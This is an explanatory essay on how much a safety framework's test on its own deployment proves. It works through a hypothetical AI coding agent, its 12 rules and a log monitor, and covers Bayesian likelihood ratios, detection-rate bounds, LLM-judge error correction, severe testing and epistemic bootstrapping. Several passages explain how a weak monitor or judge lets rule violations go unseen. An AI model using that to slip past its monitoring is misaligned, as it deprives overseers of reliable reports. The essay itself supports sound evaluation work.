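# Testing a safety framework on its own deployment, and how much such a test proves

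## What it means to test a safety framework on its own deployment

A safety framework is a set of rules, checks and procedures meant to make an AI system, or the way people use it, safer. It can be as short as a page of instructions that a few programmers write for the AI agent that edits their code. It can also be a corporate policy in which an AI developer sets out when a model becomes too dangerous to release without further protection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include thresholds of dangerous capability, security for the model's weights (its trained parameters) and limits on deployment.

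The most convenient place to try out a safety framework is its *home system*, the system or deployment it was designed for. *Self-application* means running a framework on itself, on the tool that implements it, or on the deployment it governs. The people who do this have often also written the framework, chosen the checks and reported the result.

In a hypothetical example, a software team uses an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that reads a code base, edits files and runs commands. The team writes 12 rules for the agent, including never to delete files outside the task's folder, never to write a password into the code, and to run the tests before proposing a change. The team also writes a monitor that scans the log of every task for violations. In one month, the agent works through 300 tasks and the monitor reports no violations.

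At most, the team has learned that its agent followed the framework's rules, which is *conformance*. *Effectiveness* is a separate matter and means reducing the failures or harm that the framework exists to reduce. Computer security has long included both in one definition. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *security control assessment* as a test of how far protective measures are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A measure can be implemented correctly and operate as intended without producing the desired outcome.

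*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) measured a case close to the invented one. It examined context files, the instruction files that developers keep in a code repository for coding agents to read. The agents followed the instructions well and tested and explored the code more thoroughly as a result, but their performance on two sets of programming tasks did not significantly improve. The study measured whether agents finished the task, not whether they avoided damage, so it does not show that safety rules have no effect. It does show that an agent can follow a rulebook closely, and change its behaviour because of it, without measurably improving at what the rulebook was for.

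### Who tests what

People speak of a framework "tested on itself" when they mean any of three arrangements, and the arrangements go wrong in different ways.

In the most literal kind of self-test, the framework is applied to itself or to the tool that carries it out. *paper.json* (Canedo, 2026) gives a small example from outside safety. It proposes that authors publish a data file alongside each research paper, so that AI agents reading the paper can find its claims under fixed labels, together with a list of things the paper does not claim and the exact commands that reproduce its figures. A short program checks that the file has the required fields and that its labels also appear in the paper's text. Canedo's own paper comes with such a file and passes. Canedo calls this "a necessary but weak test", since the paper was written to pass it. The test is also partial, because the convention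 includes a rule for stating theorems and the paper has no theorems.

Canedo puts more weight on the validator's rejections. It rejects a file if its labels are missing from the text or if it lacks the list of non-claims, but it checks only structure. In one trial, an AI agent had to reconstruct the definitions without the data file. It turned "dual-form theorem" into "agent-read propagation network", a phrase it had pieced together from nearby prose, and the validator passed the result. Other work applies the same kind of self-test on a larger scale. Hadley (2026), in *CANONIC*, runs rules for admitting text to a repository on the project's own repositories, and Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, apply a hazard analysis method to the AI tool that performs it.

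A framework tried only on its home system is still tested on a working product, which can behave in ways the people who wrote the rules did not expect. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes such a framework for Hyperscribe, an agent that works inside electronic health records and generates clinical notes. The framework combines scoring rubrics, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking, and every change to the agent must go through the full set of rubric tests before release. Clinicians can report problems with the agent, whereas a test on a repository of the authors' own text provides no such feedback. The framework may not fit other systems, however, because the paper credits the agent's structured outputs, limited range of actions and other design features with making the framework manageable, and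 another hospital's agent may have neither of the first two.

A test can also be a self-test because the owner grades its own compliance, and so has a stake in the result. This is true even if the framework is someone else's, as when a company grades itself against a published standard that hundreds of others use.

Distinguishing these arrangements is useful because they call for different remedies. If an outside auditor examined the invented team's logs, the team would no longer be grading itself, but the audit wouldn't show whether the 12 rules would suit any other agent. A second company that adopted the rules and graded its own results would test them on another deployment, but still without independent grading. The team as described has tested its framework only on its own deployment and has graded the results itself. If it also applied the 12 rules to its monitor's code, it would have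 all three arrangements.

Internal testing and a company's daily use of its own product become tests of a safety framework on its own deployment when the developers offer the results as evidence that the framework works. Ordinarily, developers test a product internally to find and fix faults before release, and nobody outside has to rely on the results. Daily use exposes faults that annoy staff, such as those in a broken text editor, but it can miss a safety rule that does nothing, because such a rule annoys nobody. In software engineering, a study in which the developer of a technology is both the experimenter and the subject is called an "assertion". Cantone (2014), in lecture slides on validating software technology, puts many studies in this category and adds that such a study may be a preliminary test before a more formal one.

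### Five claims for one demonstration

Authors can offer the same month of logs in support of quite different claims. In rising order of what they demand:

1. **The framework can run at all.** Someone can write the rules down, attach the monitor and get through a month without work grinding to a halt. For the invented team, 300 finished tasks settle this.
2. **The deployment conforms to it.** The agent broke none of the 12 rules. The monitor's zero supports this only as far as the monitor can see. A leaked password in a format that it does not recognise leaves the count at zero.
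3. **It detects problems.** When the agent does break a rule, the monitor flags it. A month without an alarm contains no example of this happening. The team would have to plant some breaches, or have somebody read a sample of logs by hand and compare notes with the monitor.
4. **It reduces harm.** Fewer files vanish and fewer passwords leak than would have without the rules. This takes a comparison, for instance the same agent on similar tasks with the rules removed, and a count of the damage itself, since a count of rule violations would only bring conformance in again.
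5. **It works elsewhere.** Another team, with another agent and another code base, gets the benefit too.

Zelkowitz and Wallace (1997), writing about software engineering, say the basic purpose of an experiment is to find out whether a method makes software as effective as necessary. By that standard, the relevant items on the list start at harm reduction, and the invented team has not reached that point.

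The claims are ordered by difficulty, but each does not always depend on the one before it. Rules could reduce harm even with a useless monitor, because the agent might read and follow them. The same result can also be evidence against conformance and for detection. If the monitor had flagged eight violations and a person had confirmed them, this would have shown that the agent broke rules and that the monitor could catch it. With zero flags, the conformance claim depends on the detection claim, which the month never tested. How much the zero should change anyone's mind depends on how probable it was if the agent was breaking the rules, compared with if it was following them. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio.

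Canedo's paper falls on the same scale. The convention runs, the paper conforms to it, and the validator catches malformed files but not false content. The convention is meant to benefit AI readers, but the evidence for that benefit comes from a pilot with five papers and one model, which Canedo says is too little for any quantitative claim. Canedo also says that self-application shows the convention to be sufficient only for this paper.

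### The three levels in UGAF-ITS

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) draws a related set of distinctions, sorting evidence about a governance framework into three levels. The paper's own framework, for AI in road traffic, condenses 154 obligations into 12 controls. The obligations come from the EU AI Act, the international standard for AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001) and NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk. A program then works out which controls apply to a deployment in which carmakers, roadside contractors and cloud operators each run a part.

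*Internal verification* checks whether the catalogue is consistent. The program followed every link from obligation to control to supporting document, and back again, and found no breaks. Butt and his co-authors say this confirms that they encoded the catalogue properly but gives no information about whether an expert would agree with the mapping.

*Scenario demonstration* tests whether the framework behaves as designed when the structure of the deployment changes. The program ran on four deployments, from an urban junction with twelve AI components and three owners to a rural one with two components and a single owner. Coverage, the share of the listed obligations that an active control addresses, averaged 91.7% at the urban junction and 88.1% at the rural one. An operator could reach 91.7% on paper while complying with none of the obligations. The four deployments are descriptions that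 the authors wrote based on published traffic architectures. No operator supplied data or reviewed the descriptions.

*External validation* would mean independent experts checking the mapping, practitioners carrying out audits with the program, or use in a running traffic system. The paper reports none of these and states this before its results. The planned next step is for two outside practitioners to classify 30 of the obligations independently, to see whether they agree with each other.

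Internal verification and scenario demonstration both rank near the bottom of the five claims. They show that the framework runs and that its parts are consistent with each other. The four scenarios give little evidence that it works elsewhere, because the same people wrote both the scenarios and the framework. Tests at these levels also could not have shown which version of the framework was better. When the 154 obligations were regrouped into eight controls instead of twelve, no structural measure favoured the published twelve. The paper instead defends twelve on the grounds that the coarser grouping would merge activities from different stages of a system's life.

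External validation is too broad to be a single category. Experts might endorse the mapping and auditors might find the program pleasant to use, while the accident rate at junctions stays the same. The UGAF-ITS levels mostly classify evidence by how independent it is of the framework's developers, while the five claims classify what someone concludes from it. A reader needs both, because an outsider can run a test that supports no claim above conformance, and the developers can run a proper comparison of harm themselves.

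### How often anyone goes further, and why people start at home

There seems to be no good count of how many AI safety frameworks get past the early claims, but the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction (HCI) has one. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* (Fang, Yatani and Hornbæk, 2026) reviewed 615 papers that made prominent use of the word "framework" at CHI, a leading HCI conference, between 2015 and 2024. Of these, 336 created a new framework. Only 24 (3.9%) studied and assessed an existing framework, and 11 of those 24 had at least one of the framework's original authors on the paper.

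Each paper got a single label, and one that both proposed and tested a framework was counted as a creation, so the 3.9% doesn't show that 96% of the frameworks went untested. But Fang and his co-authors also looked at how the new frameworks were justified, and report that very few came with any validation or even a concrete plan for it. They remark that the field rarely accepts claims about systems or empirical findings without validation.

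Existing research on AI points in the same direction, but less precisely. In *Toward Effective AI Governance*, Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) examined nine earlier reviews of AI governance and highlighted gaps in empirical validation. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that empirically proven methods for responsible AI are lacking.

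It is still reasonable to test a framework first on its own deployment. The team that built it has the logs, the code and colleagues who can explain an odd entry, while an outsider may need months of negotiation to see any of this. UGAF-ITS had no operator's data and had to use hypothetical deployments written for the paper. A team testing on its own deployment at least uses a real system. Such a test also takes little effort, and it catches basic faults, such as rules that contradict each other or a monitor that crashes on long logs, before anyone else spends time on the framework. A new framework also often can't be tested anywhere else. The invented team's 12 rules govern one agent in one company, and a second company has little reason to install them before anyone has seen them run.

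Fang and his co-authors also ask for less than full validation of a first version: preliminary evidence that the framework does its intended job, a statement of its assumptions, and a description of settings in which somebody could test it. For the coding team, that would take about a page stating what kind of agent and code base the rules assume, which failures the rules should make rarer, and how many of those failures, in whose repository, would show that the rules aren't working.

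## How much a passed self-test should change belief

Suppose a manager thinks the coding team's framework has a 50% chance of being effective. After the month of 300 tasks, the team tells her that the framework has passed its self-test. How much she should change her estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a pass if the framework is effective divided by the probability of a pass if it is ineffective. If the ratio is 1, she has learned nothing about effectiveness and her estimate should stay at 50%. With a ratio of 10, it should rise to about 91%.

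Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

*odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio*

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

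### Why a pass moves belief less than a failure

Suppose an effective framework passes its self-test 98% of the time and an ineffective one passes 90% of the time. Both figures are invented, but the second might be high because the team wrote the checks, ran them while still building the framework, and fixed whatever made them fail. A framework that prevents no damage can pass a test run this way.

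The likelihood ratio of a pass is 98/90, or about 1.09. The manager started at odds of 1, so a pass raises her odds to about 1.09, a probability of about 52%. If the framework fails the test, the ratio is 2/10, or 0.2, and her probability drops to about 17%.

In a hypothetical group of 200 frameworks, half of them effective, 98 effective and 90 ineffective frameworks pass the self-test, so knowing that a framework passed hardly helps to tell whether it is effective. Only 12 fail, and 10 of those are ineffective.

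The two movements also have to balance when each is multiplied by its chance of happening. The manager expects a pass 94% of the time, which would raise her probability by 2.1 percentage points, and a failure 6% of the time, which would lower it by 33.3 points. Both products are about 2 points. This holds for any test, because if she could expect the result to raise her confidence on average, she should have been more confident already. A pass that everyone expects can therefore raise confidence only slightly.

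A self-test that finds faults can therefore be more useful than one that finds none, even though it is worse news about the version under test. It also shows that the test can reject something. Suppose the team publishes the faults, repairs them and runs the test again, and the manager concludes from the record that an ineffective framework would pass only half the time. A pass on the new run then raises her belief that the framework is effective from 50% to 66%. The gain disappears if the team keeps trying until something passes and reports only that pass. Given two independent attempts, an ineffective framework passes at least once 99% of the time, and the likelihood ratio of "it passed" falls to about 1.01.

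The team probably could not make up for a weak test by repeating it. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) reproduces a conventional scale for likelihood ratios, on which anything between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" and strong evidence begins at 10. At a ratio of about 1.09 per pass, the team would need 13 independent passes to exceed 3 and 28 to reach 10. Repeated runs by one team with one set of checks are not independent, because if the checks miss a fault once, they will probably miss it again.

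### The same month and the five claims

A likelihood ratio depends on both the result and the claim being tested, so the same month of logs can be overwhelming evidence for one claim and worthless as evidence for another.

The framework can almost certainly run, since 300 finished tasks would have been very unlikely if its rules made work impossible. If the chance of that was one in a thousand, even someone who began 10% confident that the framework could run would end up more than 99% confident.

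How strongly a month with no reported violations suggests that the agent followed the rules depends on how well the monitor detects violations, as calculated in the next part of this section. The clean month is also evidence against the claim that the monitor works. A broken monitor always reports zero violations, while a perfect one reports zero only if the agent broke no rules. If the manager thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent broke none, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, and her confidence in the monitor should fall from 50% to 29%. Rereading the same log provides no further evidence about whether the monitor works.

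Evidence about harm is weak for a different reason. Serious damage is rare even without the rules. Suppose that without them the agent would destroy a file somebody needed in one task out of 1,000, and that working rules would cut this to one in 2,000. Suppose also that the team counted the damage perfectly and found none in a month of 300 tasks. That result had a probability of 86% if the rules work and 74% if they are useless. The ratio is 1.16, which raises an even chance that the rules work to 54%. Halving the damage would be a real achievement, but 300 tasks are too few to provide much evidence of it.

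Passing the test is only weak evidence that the framework works elsewhere. The month of testing covered only the team's own deployment, and rules that would fail everywhere else are nearly as likely to pass there as rules that would work more widely, especially if the team adjusted them to its own code base.

### What zero violations in 300 tasks can establish

Veterinary scientists have worked on a version of the conformance problem for decades. A country that wants to export cattle has to show that its herds are free of some infection, and its only evidence is negative tests. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The usual method is to assume that the infection is present at a chosen low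 rate and calculate the probability that the testing programme would have found at least one case.

For the coding team, let *p* be the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, *s* the share of those violations that the monitor flags, and *n* the number of tasks. The probability of at least one flag is

*1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ*

The 95% upper bound is the violation rate *p* at which the chance of at least one flag reaches 95%. If the true rate were higher, a month with no flags would happen less than one time in twenty. With 300 tasks and a monitor that detects every violation, the bound is about 1%. This matches a shortcut used in medicine, dividing 3 by the number of cases. If the monitor detects only one violation in five, the bound rises to about 5%, so an agent that broke a rule in 15 of the 300 tasks could still have produced a clean log.

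The same formula gives the likelihood ratio for conformance, here between an agent that never breaks a rule and one that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks. Under the perfect monitor, the second agent gets through the month without a flag about 5% of the time, so zero flags favour the first agent by 20 to 1 and raise the probability that the agent never breaks a rule from 50% to 95%. Under the monitor that sees one in five, the second agent gets through 55% of the time, so the ratio is 1.8 and the probability rises from 50% to 65%.

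The bounds rest on several assumptions:

- Each task carries the same chance of a violation, independently of the others.
- The monitor's detection rate is known, and is the same for every kind of violation.
- The team counted all the tasks it ran, and did not stop or restart the count depending on what it saw.
- Future tasks will resemble these 300.

False alarms are not on the list, since a false alarm could only have spoiled the zero.

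A coding agent's tasks are probably not independent. Ten tasks in the same part of the code base, with the same instructions, will tend to go right or wrong together, as cows on one farm tend to catch the same disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect, which is 1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*, where *b* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than cases from different clusters) to 1 (identical). Suppose the month's 300 tasks came in 30 batches of ten and *ρ* was 0.3. The design effect would be 3.7, making the 300 tasks equivalent to roughly 81 independent ones. The bound would then rise from 1% to about 3.6% with the perfect monitor, and from 5% to about 18% with the poor one.

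Even a 1% upper bound on the breach rate may be too high. If the rule forbids deleting a customer's database, one breach in a hundred tasks would be a disaster. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 independent tasks with no detected breaches if its monitor catches every breach, or about 15,000 if it catches a fifth of them.

### Why the monitor needs its own test

In the formula, *p* and *s* appear only as a product, so a careful agent with a good monitor can produce the same logs as a reckless agent with a poor one. Running more tasks won't distinguish the two cases, so the team has to measure *s* some other way.

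Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The coding team has answered the question about numbers. It can answer the one about thoroughness by, for example, mixing 50 logs with known violations into the ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor flags.

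If the monitor flags 10 of the 50 planted breaches, its estimated detection rate is 20%, but with only 50 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. That uncertainty carries over to the bound on violations, which could be anywhere from 3% to 9%. The planted breaches also have to resemble real ones. If the programmer who wrote the monitor's password pattern also writes the planted passwords, the monitor will do very well on them.

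Research on AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers, supports measuring a checker's accuracy separately. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort the score it produces. In their extreme case, a judge accepts every answer, so the score is 100% however bad the answers are. A more ordinary judge might wrongly accept 30% of bad answers and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. If half the answers are good, it will report about 60%. When more than 75% are good, the score will be too low.

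Lee and colleagues have people label a separate set of answers, measure the judge's two error rates on that set, and use those rates to correct the score. They note that researchers can sometimes influence how many good and bad answers the set contains. This matters for the coding team, whose real violations may be so rare that a random sample of logs would contain none. The team can fill the test set with violations, because the detection rate depends only on how the monitor responds to them.

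Correcting the raw flag rate for the judge's errors involves dividing by Youden's J, which is the share of good answers the judge gets right plus the share of bad answers it gets right, minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when J is small, the correction becomes unstable and the margin of error can widen sharply. A monitor that flags 20% of violations and 2% of innocent tasks has a J of 0.18, so the correction multiplies any error in the raw flag rate by more than five. With a monitor this weak, the team would do better to improve it than to correct for its errors.

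### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and there must have been a high probability that the hypothesis would *not* have passed so well if it were false. A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. Severity measures how well somebody has probed a claim for error, without assessing how likely the claim is to be true.

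The self-test in the example meets the first condition and fails the second. An ineffective framework had only a 10% chance of being caught.

Mayo illustrates the idea with a water plant whose cooling system discharges warm water. Inspectors take 100 readings, which average 152 degrees Fahrenheit with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 150 has a severity of about 98%, because if the mean were 150 or lower, the average would nearly always have come out below 152. The same readings test stronger claims less well, with a severity of 84% for the claim that the mean is above 151 and only 16% for the claim that it is above 153.

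The same reasoning applies to finding zero violations in 300 tasks. In an earlier formulation from Mayo (2004), a test indicates that an error is absent if the test did not detect the error but very probably would have if it were present. For the claim that the agent breaks rules in fewer than 1% of tasks, the clean month has a severity of 95% with a perfect monitor, but only 45% with a monitor that detects one violation in five.

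So far, the severity and Bayesian accounts both use the chance that a false claim would have passed anyway, but they differ on what else matters. A likelihood ratio compares a claim with a particular rival, and Mayo objects that a poor choice of rival can make a badly tested claim look strong. For example, one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it gives "90% of swans are white" infinite support relative to that rival, even though a single swan barely tests the 90% figure.

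The coding team could easily make this mistake. With a perfect monitor, the clean month gives a likelihood ratio of nearly five million to one against the alternative that the agent breaks a rule in 5% of tasks, but no one may have believed that alternative. The alternative that matters for the claim about harm is that the agent would have behaved just as well without the rules, and the clean month was equally probable if that is true.

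van Dongen and colleagues reply that severity can't do without rivals either. They change the water example so that the normal temperature is 100 degrees, while 153 still counts as an emergency. An average of 152 plainly calls for action, they argue, but the severity of "above 153" remains 16%, as if the normal temperature made no difference. Mayo answers that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would make her suspect the thermometer, and that picking 100 as the comparison makes it too easy to find support for exaggerated temperatures. Both sides have a point. The plant's operators should act on 152 degrees, and they still have poor evidence that the water has reached 153.

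Researchers also disagree about when severity matters. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that once the data are in, the severity of the test doesn't change the likelihood ratio. They treat severity as part of the design, so before running an experiment, researchers should ask how much evidence it is likely to produce and how often it would mislead them. They measure expected evidence by averaging the absolute value of the log likelihood ratio over all possible results. By that measure, a self-test that ineffective frameworks pass 20% of the time provides about 14 times as much expected evidence as one that they pass 90% of the time. More than half of the weaker test's expected evidence comes from the 6% of cases in which the framework fails it.

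Severe tests in this sense need specific predictions. In one of their examples, researchers compare two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A precise hypothesis puts the success rates at 20–30% for the first treatment and 70–80% for the second, while a vague one says only that the first succeeds less than half the time and the second more than half. When the data fit both perfectly, the precise hypothesis has a ratio of 4.37 with 8 patients, higher than the vague one's 3.89 with 40. Its ratio also falls much faster when the data don't fit. Predicting that "the monitor will flag between 40 and 45 of the 50 planted breaches" carries this kind of risk, unlike predicting that "the framework will perform well."

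For a self-test, I think the disagreement between the two accounts matters less than their shared requirement that the team find out how often an ineffective framework would pass. Until the team knows this, a pass is only weak evidence that the framework works.

### When the probabilities are invented

Nobody has measured the 98% and 90% pass rates, so the exact figure of 52% is a guess. The table keeps the starting probability at 50% and the effective framework's pass rate at 98%, and varies how often an ineffective framework passes.

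| Ineffective framework passes | Probability of effectiveness after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 17% |
| 70% | 58% | 6% |
| 50% | 66% | 4% |
| 20% | 83% | 2% |
| 5% | 95% | 2% |

A reader who thinks 90% is too high can use another row, but would need to explain why an ineffective framework would so often fail a test that its own authors wrote.

Passing an easy test is weak evidence regardless of the other guesses. If ineffective frameworks pass 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 1.11, because effective ones can't pass more than 100% of the time. A pass therefore raises an even chance to 52.6% at most. Whether the manager starts as a sceptic or an enthusiast, a pass can't raise her probability by more than 2.6 percentage points.

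The 17% probability after a failure is much less reliable. If ineffective frameworks still pass 90% of the time but effective ones pass 92% of the time instead of 98%, a failure lowers the probability only to 44%. If effective ones pass 99.9% of the time, it falls to 1%. The kind of failure also matters a lot. A crash while reading a long log could happen to any framework, but a confirmed leak that the rules were supposed to prevent is much stronger evidence against the framework. From an even start, a failure still moves belief further than a pass whenever a pass was the more likely result and effective frameworks pass more often than ineffective ones.

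The team can also measure, rather than guess, how often an ineffective framework would pass. It could run the self-test on deliberately ruined versions of the framework, with the rules deleted or replaced by irrelevant ones, and count how many pass. If 18 out of 20 do, the pass rate for ruined versions is probably between 70% and 97%. Real ineffective frameworks may be harder to catch, so their pass rate could be higher. Even at 70%, a pass could raise a 50% chance that the framework works to at most 59%.

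## Whether a method can vouch for itself

The coding team might try to measure its monitor's accuracy without planting any breaches. It has 300 logs and, for each one, a report from the monitor that the agent broke no rule. A programmer reads the first report, concludes from it that the agent broke no rule in that task, and marks the report correct. The programmer does the same with the other 299, which gives the monitor a perfect record, and the team concludes that it is reliable.

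Hardly anyone would accept this, but it is hard to say which step is wrong, because each looks harmless. Philosophers call the procedure *bootstrapping*. They have argued about it for a quarter of a century, partly because several well-established theories of knowledge seem to allow it, and partly because a rule strict enough to forbid it may also forbid people to trust what they see.

### The gas gauge

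Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a gas gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no grounds for believing either that it is reliable or that it isn't. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning in steps that come to this:

1. The gauge now reads "full".
2. The tank is now full.
3. So the gauge's reading is now correct.
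4. After many days of this, with whatever level the gauge shows: every reading so far has been correct.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that view, Roxanne is entitled to step 1 because her eyesight is reliable, and to step 2 because the gauge is reliable, even though she doesn't know that it is. Step 3 follows logically from the first two. Step 4 adds up the results, and step 5 is an ordinary generalisation from many cases. She began with no grounds for trusting the gauge and now has some, without ever checking the fuel level another way.

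In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the trouble extends beyond reliabilism. It arises for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the believer has any justification for thinking the source is reliable, and Cohen called it the problem of *easy knowledge*. In one of his examples, a table looks red, so I believe that it is red. From that alone I can infer that it isn't a white table under a red lamp. I seem to have ruled out that possibility without checking the lighting.

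Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, replaces the gauge with eyesight. Suppose I want to know whether my colour vision works, so I have somebody hold up coloured cards. The first looks red, so I conclude that it is red and that my colour vision worked. I do the same with the rest of the pack and conclude that my colour vision was right every time.

### Which step fails

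Titelbaum shows that the problem remains without the generalisation in step 5, even though that is the only step that goes beyond its premises. Suppose Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She then needs only one reading to reach step 3, from which she can deduce that the gauge is reliable. Cohen makes the same argument with an oracle, who tells him that if his colour vision ever works a certain number of times in a row, it is reliable.

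Someone could instead object to step 3 and deny *closure*, the principle that a person who has justified premises is always justified in believing what follows from them. One possible reason to deny it is that the relevant alternatives depend on the question. When Roxanne asks how much petrol she has, she is choosing between a full tank and a half-full one. The possibility of a faulty gauge becomes relevant only when she asks whether the gauge is reliable. However, denying closure has a serious drawback, because Roxanne could then be justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not in believing that the reading matches the tank.

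That leaves step 2. Roxanne should not have believed the gauge before she had some reason to trust it. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) fits this diagnosis. It distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification and defends, with qualifications, the claim that using a questionable source to evaluate its own reliability is not especially illegitimate. If that is right, the coding team went wrong when it accepted the monitor's output on the first log, before it drew any conclusion about the monitor.

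This answer is easy to accept for a gauge, since we can check the gauge with a dipstick. It becomes dangerous when applied to everything. If I may not trust my eyes until I have grounds for thinking them reliable, it is hard to see how I could get those grounds without looking at anything. Cohen starts from this dilemma. He notes that some philosophers avoid it by holding that people have grounds for trusting perception that don't come from experience, while others hold that perception needs no such grounds in advance. Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to accept that perception is reliable without having done anything to earn that entitlement.

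*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. Alston thinks sense perception is plausibly basic, along with memory and reasoning. A gas gauge isn't basic, and neither is a monitor that reads an agent's logs, since a person can read the logs too. The coding team therefore can't use the dilemma that makes step 2 hard to reject for eyesight as an excuse.

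### Circular premises and circular rules

People call several faults "circular", some more serious than others. The crudest is to put the conclusion among the premises, which Alston calls *logical circularity*. The coding team would make this mistake if it estimated the monitor's detection rate with a formula that assumed the monitor detects everything.

Roxanne doesn't do this, since the gauge's reliability isn't one of her premises. She relies on it only in that she would have no reason to accept step 2 if the gauge weren't reliable. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity* and illustrates it with a track record for eyesight. You believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I look to see whether you are right. If I collect enough such cases, I may find that 97% of perceptual beliefs were true, but I found that out by looking. Photographs don't help, because somebody has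 to look at them. The successful predictions of people who trust their senses don't help either, because we learn by observation that the predictions came true.

A third kind of circularity arises when an argument uses the rule of inference it is meant to support. Vogel's example is an argument for induction, the practice of expecting past patterns to continue. The argument is that induction is reliable because people have used it to make many predictions, and most were right when checked independently. Drawing that conclusion from past successes is itself induction. This argument is still better than Roxanne's, because the checks were independent and the predictions could have turned out false.

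A rule's support for itself does little to persuade someone who doubts the rule, because a bad rule can support itself as well as a good one can. Suppose a gambler believes that whatever has failed so far is due to succeed. His rule has lost him money every week, so by that same rule he has good reason to expect it to work next week.

Vogel proposed a ban on all such reasoning, under which nobody can justify a belief that a rule is reliable by applying that rule, whether to reach the conclusion or anything that supports it. He meant to block only the final generalisation, not the steps before it. Cohen argues that the ban can't be confined to the generalisation. I use my colour vision to reach the belief that the card is red, and that belief supports the conclusion that my colour vision is reliable, so the ban already applies to that step. Dropping the part about supporting beliefs doesn't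 help. We could then use a rule to establish that it has never yet made a mistake, but not that it is reliable, and Cohen sees no reason to treat the two differently.

Jonathan Weisberg suggested another restriction, which he called *no feedback*. Roughly, if a premise doesn't support a conclusion by itself, I can't gain support for the conclusion by reasoning from that premise through an intermediate step. A card's looking red is no evidence that my colour vision works, so I can't get that evidence by first inferring that the card is red. This seems to describe the fault well. Cohen objects that this restriction, too, would leave me knowing that the card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real one.

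Applying a safety framework to itself can involve any of the three. If the coding team runs its 12 rules over the monitor's code, it is applying the rules to part of the system that enforces them, but the test would still fail if the code contained a password. Whether the circularity undermines the test depends on where the verdict comes from. A person who reads the code can find the password. If the team instead asks the monitor whether the monitor's code is clean, the team is doing what Roxanne did.

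### Investigations that cannot come out negative

Titelbaum leaves open what is wrong with bootstrapping in general but identifies one problem with Roxanne's case. Before she first looks at the gauge, she can foresee that she will judge every reading to be correct, so nothing she does can give her a reason to think the gauge is unreliable. If the exercise can still give her a reason to think it is reliable, it is an investigation with a possible gain and no possible loss.

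Titelbaum calls this a *no-lose investigation* and defines it by three conditions. At the start, the investigator has no justification for the claim. She knows that at a particular later time she will have no justification for denying it. She also knows that if the claim is true, she will by then have justification for believing it. He argues that no correct theory of justification allows all three to hold at once, apart from a few special cases such as investigators who expect to lose their memory.

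In his main example, a king hears a rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer, and orders him to tell the court about his conquests. If the rumour is true, Giacomo must tell true stories, and if it is false, he must invent convincing ones, on pain of death. The king knows that he will hear stories of seduction either way. If the rumour and all the stories are in fact true, has the king learned anything about whether the rumour is true?

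Judged by the likelihood ratio, the answer is no, because the stories were equally probable whether or not the rumour was true. A reliabilist may say that the king came to know the truth because he heard it from a source that was in fact reliable. Titelbaum shows how strange this is, since a king who values justified beliefs would then have a reason to attend the performance even though he already knows what he will hear.

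Vogel had anticipated part of this criticism and offered consciousness as a counterexample. I know that I am conscious through a process that could never lead me to conclude otherwise, yet nothing is wrong with that process. Titelbaum replies that this case doesn't meet his first condition, because there is no earlier time when I could investigate whether I am conscious but lacked justification for believing that I am.

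Titelbaum also argues that to rule out no-lose investigations, a theory would have to deny closure, accept free entitlements of Wright's kind, deny that anyone is ever justified in believing anything, or adopt a principle called *negative self-intimation*. This principle says that whenever I lack justification for a claim, I have justification for believing that I lack it. Under it, the king could notice at the end of the evening that he had no real support for the rumour. Since he knows that he would have support if the rumour were true, he could infer that it is false, so the investigation would have had a possible loss. Titelbaum tentatively suggests that part of what people mean by an independent check may be that the person checking is in a position to find out if the news is bad.

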